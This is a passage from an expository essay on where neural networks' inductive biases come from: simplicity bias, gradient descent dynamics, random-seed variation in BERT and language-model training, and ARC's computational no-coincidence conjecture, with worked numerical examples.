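NAND is missing only because the parameter values are so coarsely spaced; weights of −1 and b = 1.5 would produce it. But no parameters can produce XOR. The unit would have to return 0 when both inputs are 0, so b could not be positive. It would also have to return 1 for each input alone, so w₁ + b and w₂ + b would both have to be positive. Because b could not be positive, w₁ + w₂ + b would then be positive too, and the unit would wrongly return 1 when both inputs are 1. The map therefore has both a restriction bias, which rules out XOR, and a preference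 bias of 12 to 1 for "always 0" over AND.

Suppose the unit learns from the three examples in which at least one input is 0, and the right output for each is 0. The only functions that fit are "always 0" and AND. A learner that picked one of these functions at random would predict 0 for the remaining input, two 1s, half the time. One that picked at random among the 13 settings that fit would predict 0 about 92 per cent of the time. This doesn't conflict with the no-free-lunch theorems, because the second learner does badly if the right function is AND.

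"Always 0" is more common than "always 1" because the unit is designed to return 0 when the sum is exactly 0. If the parameters came from a continuous range symmetric around zero, the sum would almost never be exactly 0. Reversing the signs of all three parameters would then turn each function into its opposite, so the two constant functions would be equally common.

### Random settings of a larger network

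Valle Pérez and colleagues carried out the same count by sampling. Their network had seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one yes-or-no output. The inputs can be combined in 128 ways, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, or about 3 × 10³⁸. They sampled up to ten billion parameter settings at random and recorded which function each one computed.

Some functions appeared many times in the sample. If all functions had been equally probable, almost certainly none would have appeared twice. The r-th most probable function had a probability close to 1/(88.7 × r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2¹²⁸. By this formula, the most probable function has a probability of about 1 per cent. If the pattern continues through the whole list, the probabilities of the most and least probable functions differ by 39 orders of magnitude. Most of that range is extrapolated, since ten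 billion samples can cover only about ten orders of magnitude.

The common functions were simple. Valle Pérez and colleagues measured this by writing each function's 128 outputs as a string of 0s and 1s and computing its Lempel-Ziv complexity, which is low for repetitive strings. Other measures, such as the length of the shortest logical expression for the function, gave similar results. They chose these measures independently of the network. This matters because, as Ebtekar and colleagues point out, one can describe any preference as a preference for simplicity by inventing a language in which the preferred functions have short descriptions.

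Valle Pérez and colleagues also had a theoretical reason to expect the result. A theorem about maps from inputs to outputs puts a ceiling on the probability of an output x when the inputs are random:

P(x) ≤ 2^(−aK(x) + b)

K(x) is the approximate complexity of the output, and a and b depend on the map but not on x. If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the upper bound on the output's probability. The theorem applies to maps that are simple to describe, and it also predicts well which folded shapes are common among random RNA sequences. It implies that if some outputs are much more probable than others, the probable ones are simple, but it does not prove that a given map has any bias.

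### Spare weights

The bias arises partly because a simple function can leave many of the network's parameters free to vary. Suppose a network has ten hidden units, each with three incoming parameters and one outgoing weight, all limited to −1, 0 or 1. If two units are enough to compute a function, the other eight can have outgoing weights of 0. Their 24 incoming parameters can then take any values, so at least 3²⁴ settings, or about 282 billion, compute this function. A function that needs nine units leaves only three parameters free in this way, which gives 27 settings.

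*Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) extends this argument to networks with continuous weights. These are harder to handle because settings in which some weights are exactly zero have no volume. Madhow and Wang therefore prove that shifting all the weights slightly does not change the function much, so each small network corresponds to a whole region of settings of the large one.

They use this to study a learner that picks at random among all the settings that fit the training data. The network has D layers of W units, and each unit computes a ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. If a smaller network with d layers of w units could also give the right answers, then the learner's error rate on new inputs is, with high probability, at most about

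(w × d × W × D) / n

where n is the number of examples. (The formula leaves out constants and logarithms.) For a network with 10 layers of 1,000 units and a smaller one with 3 layers of 10, the numerator is 300,000. The large network has about 9 million weights, so by this rough measure the learner needs far fewer examples than it has weights. It never looks for a simple function, but most of the settings that fit compute something close to one.

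### Changing the strength of the preference

Even if networks prefer simple functions, some other property might be what makes them generalise. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested this by changing the preference. They used a network with seven yes-or-no inputs and ten layers of 40 units, each computing tanh, an S-shaped curve. They drew its weights at random from bell curves with standard deviations from 1 to 8, because a wider spread makes such a network compute more complex functions.

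They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit the 64 examples. When the right function was simple, networks that started with a spread of 1 generalised much better than those that started with a spread of 8. When it was very complex, both did badly. A learner that picked at random among the functions that fit did no better than chance, as the no-free-lunch theorems imply.

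The much worse result with a spread of 8 is surprising, because this network was also strongly biased towards simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that it gave the simplest ones about 10²⁵ times the average probability. But each extra bit of complexity roughly doubles the number of functions, so the probability of each function has to halve for all levels of complexity to be equally likely. With a spread of 1, the probability fell at almost exactly this rate, and a random setting was about equally likely to land on any level. With a spread of 8, it fell more slowly, so complex functions were more likely overall.

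A wider spread also changes where training begins, so it could have affected the optimiser as well as the preference. To separate the two, the researchers predicted the results without using an optimiser. A function that is wrong on a fraction e of all inputs fits m random examples with a probability of about (1 − e)ᵐ. With 64 examples, this is 27 per cent for a function that is wrong 2 per cent of the time, and about 0.1 per cent for one that is wrong 10 per cent of the time. The researchers multiplied this probability by how often random weights produced functions of each complexity. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports a close match between these predictions and the results of 1,000 training runs.

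This is good evidence that the parameter-function map was the main source of the bias in these small networks. The evidence from larger networks is less direct, because they were too big for the full calculation. The 2023 version reports that a wider spread also led to more errors on MNIST and CIFAR-10, two standard collections of small images.

### The activation function

The spread of the weights mattered because the units computed tanh. In ReLU networks, Mingard and colleagues found that the spread barely changed the preference. The activation function, which each unit applies to its weighted sum, appears to be one of the main sources of the bias. A ReLU's output is a straight line with one bend, so it takes many ReLUs to build a function that goes up and down repeatedly, while a single unit that computed a sine wave could do this.

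*Neural Redshift* (2024) traced the preference for simple functions in typical architectures largely to ReLUs. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had a program design new activation functions. The program described each function by its height at about 50 points, joined by straight lines. It trained a network with one activation function, measured the network's performance on held-out examples, adjusted the heights and started again with fresh random weights. To measure how complex the trained networks were, the researchers followed each network's output along a straight path between two training examples and added up its rises and falls.

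When the task was to classify images and the program started from a ReLU, it ended with something very like the GeLU, a smoothed ReLU that engineers already use widely. When the same images came with a different task, to return a digit's value as a number, the program found irregular activation functions that did better than ReLUs. Networks that used them computed more complex functions. (Why a preference suits one task and not another is a question about success rather than origin.)

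Teney and colleagues suggest that researchers arrived at ReLUs and similar activation functions by trial and error on popular tasks such as image classification. If so, networks have this bias partly because engineers kept the designs that worked.

### The path of gradient descent

A network's architecture can allow more than one solution, in which case the optimiser determines which one training reaches. For example, suppose a model with two weights, f = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, is trained on a single example with input (1, 2) and correct answer 5. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fit perfectly, so the solutions form a line.

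The gradient of the squared error is 2(f − 5) times the input (1, 2). Gradient descent takes the weights from (0, 0) to (1, 2). If the weights start at (2, −1), the model's first output is also 0, so gradient descent takes the same steps and ends at (3, 1). As in the earlier two-weight example, the starting weights affect the answer to a new input. For (2, 1), the model that started at (0, 0) returns 4 and the other returns 7.

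Every update is a multiple of the input, so the weights can move only along the direction (1, 2). That direction is at right angles to the line of solutions, so gradient descent goes to the solution nearest its starting point. Starting from zero, it finds the solution with the smallest weights. A developer could have got the same result by adding a penalty on large weights, but here gradient descent reaches it without one. Researchers call this the implicit bias of gradient descent. The same argument applies to linear models with more weights and more examples, because each update is a combination of the training inputs.

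A different optimiser can follow a different path. If it uses only the sign of each slope and moves every weight by the same small amount, both weights rise together from 0 to 5/3.

We can also keep gradient descent and change the model. If we replace w₁ with u₁² and w₂ with u₂², the model can still represent every solution in which neither weight is negative. But the gradient for each u is now proportional to u, so small values grow slowly at first and then faster. The second input is twice as large as the first, so u₂ grows at twice the percentage rate of u₁. If both start at 0.01, u₂ becomes large enough to fit the example almost by itself before u₁ has grown much.

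| Model | Optimiser | Start | Final w₁ and w₂ | Answer for (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ and w₂ | Gradient descent | (0, 0) | 1 and 2 | 4 |
| w₁ and w₂ | Gradient descent | (2, −1) | 3 and 1 | 7 |
| w₁ and w₂ | Equal steps | (0, 0) | 1.67 and 1.67 | 5 |
| u₁² and u₂² | Gradient descent | (0.01, 0.01) | 0.02 and 2.49 | 2.5 |

The last model resembles a deep linear network, which has several layers but no activation functions. Simon and colleagues describe work showing that such networks learn the strongest patterns in their data first and weaker ones later. Smaller starting weights and more layers strengthen this tendency.

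Gradient descent has other known biases. When a straight boundary can separate two classes of examples, gradient descent on the logarithmic loss slowly approaches the boundary with the widest gap on either side.

### How a lesson about one input affects another

Simon and colleagues also describe a setting in which theorists can derive the combined effect of architecture and gradient descent. If the weights move only slightly during training, the network's output changes almost in proportion to the changes in the weights. One can then calculate how much training on an input x′ will change the answer for another input x:

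K(x, x′) = (gradient of f at x) · (gradient of f at x′)

The gradients are of the network's output with respect to its weights, and the dot means multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results. K is called the neural tangent kernel.

In the model with weights w₁ and w₂, the gradient of the output with respect to the weights is the input. K is therefore 4 for the pair (2, 1) and (1, 2), and 5 for (1, 2) with itself. Each time training raises the answer for (1, 2) by 5, it raises the answer for (2, 1) by 4. The answer for (2, 1) rises from 0 to 4 if the weights start at (0, 0), and from 3 to 7 if they start at (2, −1). Real networks have far more complicated kernels, but theorists can often use them to predict the average error on new data accurately.

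The method works only if the weights stay near their starting values, which theorists call the lazy regime. In the rich regime, the weights move further and the units learn new features. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment that shows the difference, training a network with 200 hidden units to imitate one with three and multiplying the larger network's output by a constant. With a constant of 30, the weights hardly moved, although the loss fell. With a constant of 0.1, the weights grew and lined up with those of the three units. Because lazy networks do not learn features, theories based on them often overestimate how much data a real network needs. Recent evidence suggests, however, that language models stay close to the lazy regime during fine-tuning.

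### The learning rate and flat solutions

The size of the steps also contributes a bias. Suppose the loss for one weight w is a valley of the form ½cw², where c measures how sharply the valley curves. One step of gradient descent multiplies w by 1 − ηc, where η is the learning rate. If η is 0.1 and c is 15, each step multiplies w by −0.5, so w alternates in sign and shrinks towards the minimum at 0. If c is 25, each step multiplies w by −1.5, so w moves further from the minimum. Gradient descent therefore cannot settle in a valley of this shape if c is greater than 2/η, which is 20 here.

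The curvature of a real network's loss varies with direction. In experiments with several architectures, the greatest curvature rose during training until it was close to 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and then hovered there. Simon and colleagues report that if each step uses all the training data, one can model the whole path of such a run as smooth descent with an added penalty on curvature. The penalty grows with the learning rate.

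A preference for flat solutions, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, does not by itself explain why gradient descent generalises well. Two settings of the weights can compute the same function, and so generalise equally well, but have very different curvatures. Suppose a model multiplies its input by a × b, and the right multiplier is 1. The settings (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function, yet the greatest curvature of the squared-error loss is 4 at the first and about 200 at the second. Simon and colleagues list the question of why lower curvature sometimes improves generalisation as unsolved.

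### Singular learning theory

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory measures the room around a solution in a way that does not depend on such rescaling. It considers the volume of settings whose loss is within ε of the lowest loss in a region. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε raised to the power λ, so a smaller λ means that more room remains. The value of λ is ½ at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1).

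A model with one weight shows how λ can differ between functions. The model returns w²x, and its loss is the squared error on the input 1. If the right answer is 0, the loss is w⁴, which stays below 0.0001 for any w between −0.1 and 0.1. If the right answer is 1, the loss stays that low only in two intervals of width 0.01, around 1 and −1. The range of weights that keeps the loss below the limit is ten times as wide for the first function as for the second. If we tighten the limit to 0.00000001, it is a hundred times as wide. The first function has a λ of ¼, and the second has a λ of ½.

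A Bayesian learner that starts with a smooth spread of probability over the weights multiplies the probability of each setting by e^(−n × loss), where n is the number of examples and the loss is the average per example. Settings much more than 1/n above the lowest loss L in a region then contribute little. The total for the region is roughly e^(−nL), multiplied by a volume of (1/n)^λ. Minus the logarithm of this total is the free energy of the region:

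nL + λ log n

The learner favours the region with the lowest free energy. Suppose region A has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 20, while region B has a loss of 0.11 and a λ of 5. With 10,000 examples, the free energy is about 1,184 for A and 1,146 for B, so the learner favours B, which fits slightly worse but has a larger volume of near-optimal parameters. With 20,000 examples, the free energy is about 2,198 for A and 2,250 for B, so the learner favours A. As data accumulate, the learner can switch quite suddenly from a simpler solution to a more accurate one.

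The formula also shows why the number of parameters is a poor guide to a network's complexity. In an ordinary statistical model, where each parameter has its own effect on the output, λ is half the number of parameters, but in a network with many spare weights it can be much lower. Using λ is the continuous counterpart of counting parameter settings.

According to Simon and colleagues, researchers in this tradition try to understand training itself as a sequence of such switches. This requires a further argument, because the free energy describes a learner that weighs all the settings at once, whereas gradient descent follows a single path through them.

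### Can random guessing replace gradient descent?

If the parameter-function map supplies most of the bias, then a learner that guesses weights at random until some fit the data should generalise about as well as gradient descent. Chiang and colleagues reported that it did in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (2023). They found that networks with random weights did well on test data as long as they had a low loss on the training data, and concluded that the implicit bias of gradient descent is not needed to explain generalisation.

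*Neural Redshift* accepts the result but disputes the title's claim that the loss landscape is what matters. The result held when squared error replaced the logarithmic loss, but disappeared when the network was replaced by an architecture built to have no preference for simple functions. On this reading, random guessing works because nearly all random settings of an ordinary network compute simple functions, and simple functions that fit the training data tend to be right.

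Other evidence also suggests that generalisation doesn't depend on a particular optimiser. Valle Pérez and colleagues cite comparisons in which stochastic gradient descent, which uses a small random batch of examples at each step, beat plain gradient descent by at most a few percentage points. Networks also generalise when developers train them without gradients. Madhow and Wang's theorem gives a guarantee for a learner that guesses weights at random until it finds some that fit, although this would take far too long in practice.

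Their guarantee gets weaker as the network gets larger, whereas real networks often generalise better when they have more weights. The two are compatible, because a guarantee of this kind can be much too pessimistic, but the theorem doesn't explain why size helps. Wrong labels weaken the guarantee further. If a fixed fraction of the training labels is wrong, the limit on the error rate becomes roughly that fraction multiplied by the network's width. For a network 1,000 units wide with one wrong label in every hundred, the limit is roughly 10, which guarantees nothing because an error rate can't exceed 1.

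Random guessing also fails for some models. In the example with weights w₁ and w₂, a learner that picks at random among the solutions with both weights between −10 and 10 could give any answer from −12.5 to 17.5 for the input (2, 1), while gradient descent from (0, 0) always gives 4. This model's architecture contributes very little preference among the solutions, and the optimiser contributes nearly all of it. In the single unit with 27 settings, the map alone produced a strong preference, so how much the optimiser matters depends on the architecture.

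Mingard and colleagues distinguish the question of why large networks generalise at all from why some generalise somewhat better than others. They offer the parameter-function map as an answer to the first question only. They accept that the optimiser may add useful biases of its own, and that much of the recent progress in large models probably comes from biases other than simplicity.

The optimiser may matter even more when the aim is to explain a particular behaviour. A seemingly small difference of two percentage points in average error is little help in predicting whether a program will go for a coin or run past it.

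There may be no general answer to how much of the bias comes from the architecture and how much from the optimiser, because the effect of changing one depends on the other. In the table of four models, changing the optimiser changed the model's answer from 4 to 5, and changing the form of the model changed it from 4 to 2.5, but neither effect is fixed. A researcher can still measure the effect of changing one while keeping the other the same.

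### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues argue that results like these are the beginnings of a single theory, which they call learning mechanics. It would describe how a network's weights move during training, much as mechanics in physics describes how physical systems move. It would predict totals and averages, such as the loss on new data, but not what happens to individual weights.

The theory's most useful prediction so far concerns the learning rate. In networks set up the usual way, the best learning rate falls as the layers get wider, so developers would have to search for it again at each size. Theorists worked out how to rescale the starting weights and the step sizes so that the best learning rate stays nearly constant. Developers can then find it on a small network and use it on a large one.

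The theory is much weaker on other points. A large model's loss falls along a smooth curve, called a scaling law, as developers add data, computing power and weights. Researchers can measure the curve's steepness, but no theory reliably predicts it from the data and the architecture. It is also unclear why Adam and Muon, two optimisers that rescale their steps, consistently beat simpler methods at training large language models.

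Some findings suggest that architectural details matter less than expected. Convolutional networks and transformers classify images about equally well when they have the same data, computing power and training recipe. Two image generators with different architectures produced almost identical pictures when they started from the same random noise. The explanation for their shared bias would have to be something the architectures have in common, or the data.

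Simon and colleagues also leave open whether networks in general minimise some measure of complexity among the functions that fit the training data. Theorists have proved such results only for special cases, and the measure varies. In one case it is the size of the weights, and in another it is the width of the gap between classes. Candidates for a general measure include the length of the shortest program that computes the function and the size of the smallest circuit that computes it.

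## Chance and coincidence in what a network learns

Even when developers fix the objective, data, architecture and optimiser, training depends on random numbers. A program generates these from a starting number called the random seed, which usually determines the initial weights and the order of the training examples.

### A hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned Google's language model BERT 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every run started with the same BERT weights, and only the order of the examples and the initial weights of a small classifier on top of BERT varied. On new sentences of the same kind as the training data, every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent.

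The researchers then tested the copies on sentences designed to expose the shortcut of assuming that one sentence follows from another whenever the other contains all its words. By this rule, "the lawyer visited the doctor" would follow from "the doctor visited the lawyer". On examples like this one, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

McCoy and colleagues suggest that the copies varied because a network's inductive bias is weak and favors many solutions equally, and that a stronger bias might reduce the variation. But the copies behaved fairly consistently on five of the test's six main categories of sentence, so the objective, data and bias determined most of what they did.

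Some differences between runs come from the test rather than the networks. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tuning runs for each of two sizes of BERT. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs. With an unlimited supply of test examples, this would fall to an estimated 0.21, so most of the apparent variation was luck with particular questions. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so nearly all the variation reflected real differences between the networks.

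### Variation between runs of language models

More recent studies vary the seed during pre-training. *PolyPythias* (2025) added 45 training runs to an existing family of models, with nine new seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Training mostly went the same way whatever the seed, though a few runs were outliers. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) used some of these runs to trace which kinds of text influenced the models at each stage of training. The pattern was similar across seeds, except in one run whose training had failed.

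Training runs can show the same pattern to different degrees. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a stage of training at which models do worse than chance on a task involving a repeated name. All nine runs of a 160-million-weight model went through this stage, but accuracy at the lowest point was 14.7 per cent in one run and 36.3 per cent in another. Replacing the repeated name with a different one reduced the models' preference for the wrong answer in every run, so the dip seems to have the same trigger each time, though the seed affects its depth.

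*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measures how much models trained with different seeds disagree about the next token. Early in training, the models quickly became more alike, then quickly grew apart. The larger models later slowly became more alike again, but the smallest never did. The models agreed sooner and more reliably on common words than on rare ones, which suggests that chance matters most where the data constrain the models least.

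The final loss varies by a similar amount whether the initial weights, the data order or both differ between runs. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that, for a model with 300 million weights, the standard deviation of the final loss was 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. If the two effects were independent and additive, the last figure would be about 0.0105 (the square root of 0.0076² + 0.0072²). A likely explanation is that training amplifies small differences, so either source of randomness alone is enough to produce most of the variation. Each figure comes from only five runs, but the paper cites earlier work consistent with this result.

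In a fine-tuning project described in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), repeating the same recipe with new random seeds produced about twice as much variation as the error bar researchers usually quote, which covers only the choice of test questions. A researcher who compared training recipes by running each one once could easily credit a recipe with an improvement that came from the seed.

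### Path dependence

Training is path dependent if its result depends on the order of events during training, and not only on the solutions the learning process tends toward in the end. Suppose a model is a single number, w, trained on two examples whose answers are 1 and 3, and each step of gradient descent moves w halfway to the current example's answer. Starting from 0, a run that begins with the 1 goes to 0.5 and then to 1.75. A run that begins with the 3 goes to 1.5 and then to 1.25. If training stops there, the order of the examples explains the difference. If the developer makes many more passes and slowly lowers the learning rate, both runs approach 2, and the order no longer matters.

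Variation between seeds does not prove path dependence. A learner that guesses weights at random until some fit the data follows no training path, yet it can find different functions with different seeds. Mingard and colleagues could predict, without using an optimiser, how their small networks would generalise, which suggests that the path had little effect there.

The BERT copies provide some evidence on the other side. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a study by Juneja and others, who found that the copies that used the shortcut lay in separate basins of the loss from those that did not. A basin is a region of low loss surrounded by higher loss. Gradient descent generally moves downhill, so a copy that has settled in one basin will probably stay there, and something earlier in each run must have determined which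 basin it reached. But the study does not show whether a different order of examples would have changed the proportion of copies that used the shortcut.

### Memory of initialisation

In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) studied how long a network's initial weights continue to matter. They trained ResNets, a common type of image network, on CIFAR-10, varying the scale of the random initial weights from 0.1 to 2.5 with ten seeds at each scale. They measured "initialisation memory" as the gap in average test accuracy between the best scale and the worst.

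| Training method (batches of 128 images) | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent, low learning rate | 26.5 |
| AdamW | 4.7 |
| Adam | 4.3 |
| Muon | 4.0 |
| Stochastic gradient descent, higher learning rate and a penalty on large weights | 0.3 |
| A standard, well-tuned recipe | 0.0 |

In the first row, the networks got more than 99.5 per cent of the training images right at every scale, but their accuracy on new images ranged from about 85 per cent down to about 59 per cent. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 hardly changed the gap.

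A model with two weights shows why longer training may not help. The model multiplies its input by a × b. A step of gradient descent changes a by −h × b and b by −h × a, where h is proportional to the learning rate and the current error. The algebra then gives

new a² − b² = (1 − h²) × old a² − b²

If h is 0.01, one step removes only a ten-thousandth of the initial imbalance between the weights, and h shrinks towards zero as the model fits the data better. A penalty on large weights that shrinks both weights by 1 per cent at each step reduces the imbalance by about 2 per cent per step, roughly 200 times as much.

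Das and colleagues therefore measure time by how much regularisation has built up, where regularisation means anything other than the fit to the data that pushes training towards some solutions. For a penalty on large weights, the total is the penalty's strength multiplied by the sum of the learning rates over all steps. In one comparison, a total of 0.94 left a gap of 17.4 points, while a total of 4.7 left a gap of less than one point.

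Das and colleagues conclude that the preference for simple functions that matters in practice comes from regularisation during training, not from the random network at the start. Their results support only part of this. They varied the scale of the initial weights, so their measure could miss a preference that the architecture creates at every scale and that survives training. They also averaged over ten seeds, so results could still depend on the random draw, even for the recipe with a gap of zero. They tested only image networks on one small dataset.

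### What a seed explains

Suppose a copy of BERT trained with seed 41 uses the shortcut, and a copy trained with seed 42 does not. By Woodward's test, the seed is part of the explanation, so the behaviour is not a brute fact. Researchers can reproduce the behaviour by training again with the same seed, provided the hardware does the arithmetic identically.

But this explanation barely generalises. It gives no reason to expect that seed 41 will lead to the shortcut with a different dataset, or that seed 43 will behave like seed 42, so it is useless for predicting what an untried seed will do.

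A deeper explanation may still exist. Researchers might find that many seeds share some feature of the initial weights, or of the first few batches, that favours the shortcut. Even if they don't, they might explain why a certain proportion of seeds lead to the shortcut. A coin's symmetry similarly explains why about half of all tosses land heads, but not why a particular toss did.

### Outrageous coincidences

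A finished network is a mathematical object, so one can ask why it has a certain property without asking what caused it to exist. The mathematician Timothy Gowers proposed that every apparently outrageous coincidence in mathematics has a reason. For example, nobody has proved that every digit appears equally often in π, but mathematicians believe it because they see no reason for it to be false. If 11 per cent of the digits turned out to be 3s, they would expect to find an explanation.

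The reason need not be a proof. Prime numbers that leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4 are, in a certain sense, more common than those that leave a remainder of 1. Mathematicians have a rough argument for why, but they can prove it only by assuming strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, which is unproved.

*A computational no-coincidence principle* (2025), a post by Eric Neyman for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), turns Gowers's idea into a precise conjecture. ARC does theoretical research on AI safety. The conjecture concerns reversible circuits that take a string of 3n bits and return a string of the same length. Reversible means that different inputs always give different outputs. A circuit has property P if no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros.

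When n is 10, the strings have 30 bits. The last ten bits of the input must be 0 and the other 20 can be anything, so 2²⁰ inputs qualify, or about a million. If the circuit shuffled strings at random, each of these inputs would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that ends in ten zeros. About 1,024 of them should therefore do so. The probability that none does is roughly

(1 − 1/1,024)^1,048,576 ≈ e^(−1,024)

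or about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. A circuit with property P therefore seems to call for a reason, and some circuits have an obvious one. If a circuit flips every bit, an input that ends in ten zeros gives an output that ends in ten ones.

### The verifier

The conjecture says that some computer program, called a verifier, can check such reasons. The verifier receives a circuit and an extra string called the advice, which can point out structure in the circuit. It must run in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size. It must also meet two conditions:

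1. For every circuit with property P, there is advice of polynomial length that makes the verifier accept.
2. For 99 per cent of random reversible circuits, no advice makes the verifier accept.

A program that accepted everything would meet only the first condition, and one that rejected everything would meet only the second. Checking every relevant input would work for small circuits, but when n is 100 there are about 10⁶⁰ such inputs. Checking a sample does not work either, because even when n is only 10, a hundred random tests of an ordinary circuit would produce no output ending in ten zeros about 91 per cent of the time.

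The verifier may accept some circuits that lack property P. Suppose a circuit leaves the first ten of its 30 bits unchanged and scrambles the other 20 without regard to them. That leaves only 1,024 separate cases, each with a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing ten zeros, so the circuit has about a 37 per cent chance of having property P. For some of the circuits that do have it, the unchanged bits may be the only structure anyone can identify. The verifier has to accept those circuits on that basis, even though most circuits of this kind lack the property.

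This tolerance makes the conjecture much weaker than NP = coNP, a famous claim in computer science. A single input that breaks property P is enough to prove that a circuit lacks it. NP = coNP would imply that there is also always a short proof when no such input exists. The conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP if its second condition covered all circuits without property P, instead of 99 per cent of random circuits. Most experts, including ARC's researchers, think NP = coNP is false, but ARC's researchers point out that nearly all, though not all, random objects look random.

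### Comparison with the principle of sufficient reason

Under the no-coincidence principle, only facts that are far too unlikely to occur by chance need an explanation, whereas the principle of sufficient reason applies to every fact. Jacob Hilton of ARC gives the example of 1,024 possibilities, the number that ten bits can distinguish. If each has a 1 per cent chance of being true, about ten of them will be, and nobody should look for a reason behind each one.

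This partly answers Della Rocca's challenge to say which facts may be brute. A mathematical fact may lack a reason if it is no more surprising than one would expect, given how many similar facts there are. But this answer depends on a standard of chance. ARC's first version of the conjecture, about ordinary circuits that always return 1, failed partly because many natural ways of generating random circuits mostly produce circuits with a constant output, so such an output is no coincidence. Similarly, if most random settings of a network's weights compute simple functions, then no special structure in its particular weights is required for it to compute one, though one can still ask why the architecture favours simple functions.

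Differences between seeds are usually not outrageous coincidences either. If one of a hundred copies of BERT does unusually well on a test, the no-coincidence principle does not imply that the result has any explanation beyond chance.

### From circuits to trained networks

ARC cares about the conjecture because a trained network has a far lower loss than a random one, and ARC wants to know what about the finished weights makes the loss low, not just how training produced it. ARC believes such an explanation exists because it believes something like Gowers's principle. Neyman writes that if the conjecture is false, ARC may lose confidence that networks are explainable in this sense and change direction.

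The conjecture covers only one property of one kind of circuit, so a proof would not settle the question for neural networks. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) proposes a version for them. It argues that very wide random networks behave like random functions if their activation function is nonlinear and its output averages zero over inputs drawn from a bell curve. ReLU does not meet the second condition because its output is never negative. The paper takes no position on whether its version is true, and adds that the networks might need to be exponentially wide.

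The conjecture also would not guarantee an explanation that people can understand. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, an explanation could be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible, because its purpose is to let an algorithm estimate how the network will behave. Mechanistic interpretability, the more common approach, looks for causal explanations inside networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a conjecture called the Principle of Explanatory Optimism and argue that the field's work presupposes it.

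### Objections and progress

In the discussion of *A computational no-coincidence principle*, one critic argues that some mathematical truths have no explanation shorter than checking them. Simple programs often behave in ways that nobody can predict without running them, and some theorems have only astronomically long proofs. ARC's researchers reply that a reason need not be a proof and that most such facts are not outrageous. For instance, it isn't surprising that some program stops after exactly 100 steps. This reply answers the objection in ordinary cases, but the critic also argues that any fixed system for stating reasons will miss some truths, and that some of these might look like coincidences. This second argument is harder to dismiss, but it doesn't provide a family of circuits that refutes the conjecture.

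There is little direct evidence. Neyman reports that randomly chosen small circuits with property P had very obvious structure, but this might not hold for large ones. Glauber De Bona shows in *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) that, given an extra assumption, the conjecture implies a version in which the 99 per cent is very close to 100, although the verifier may then take far longer to run. He leans towards thinking the conjecture is false. Refuting it would be very hard, because a refutation would also settle the best-known open problem in computer science by proving that P ≠ NP.

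David Matolcsi, who used to work at ARC, argues in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025) that a language model predicts "Obama" after "Barack" because the two words appear together in its training text, and that nothing deeper inside the model explains why they do. If an explanation can assume such facts without explaining them, it is unclear why it can't also assume that the model always tells the truth.

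In 2026 an ARC researcher replied that ARC now lets an explanation take simple facts about the data as given, but requires it to account for everything the network computes from them. For example, an explanation of a chess model should predict how much less often the model wins after losing its queen, without anyone playing out games to check. This boundary between data and computation is clearer than the previous one, but the researcher admits that separating facts about the data from tests of the network still needs work.

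The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since moved on to more concrete problems. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple type of network from its weights. On average over random weights, the algorithm is more efficient than running the network on sample inputs. Trained networks are harder because the algorithm needs information about the structure that training has added. According to the post, ARC does not fully understand any non-trivial problem of this kind.

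Structure could also be present but impossible to find. Most cryptographers believe that one can scramble a program so thoroughly that nobody can feasibly learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs. If a network's weights were scrambled like this, studying them would be hopeless. ARC hopes to avoid the problem by recording structure as training creates it.

A network's training history can also be a very short description of the network. AlphaZero learned without a training set, so the rules of its games, its learning algorithm and a random seed are in principle enough to determine all its weights. But predicting AlphaZero's moves from this description would require repeating the training first. The post suggests that useful advice might consist of the short program that repeats the training and a series of longer programs, each faster to run than the last.

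## Why a network's inductive bias suits real data

A preference for simple functions, whatever its origin, helps a network only if simple functions tend to be right. An experiment with meaningless labels made networks' success look puzzling.

### Networks that fit random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2017), Zhang and colleagues gave random labels to the training pictures in image datasets such as CIFAR-10, which contains 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. A frog might be labelled a ship. Standard networks still learned nearly every training label, but they did badly on new pictures because there was no pattern to learn. When the same networks trained on the correct labels, they did well on both the training pictures and new ones.

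Zhang and colleagues also switched off three techniques that developers use to discourage a network from memorising its data, including a penalty on large weights. The networks did only slightly worse on new pictures.

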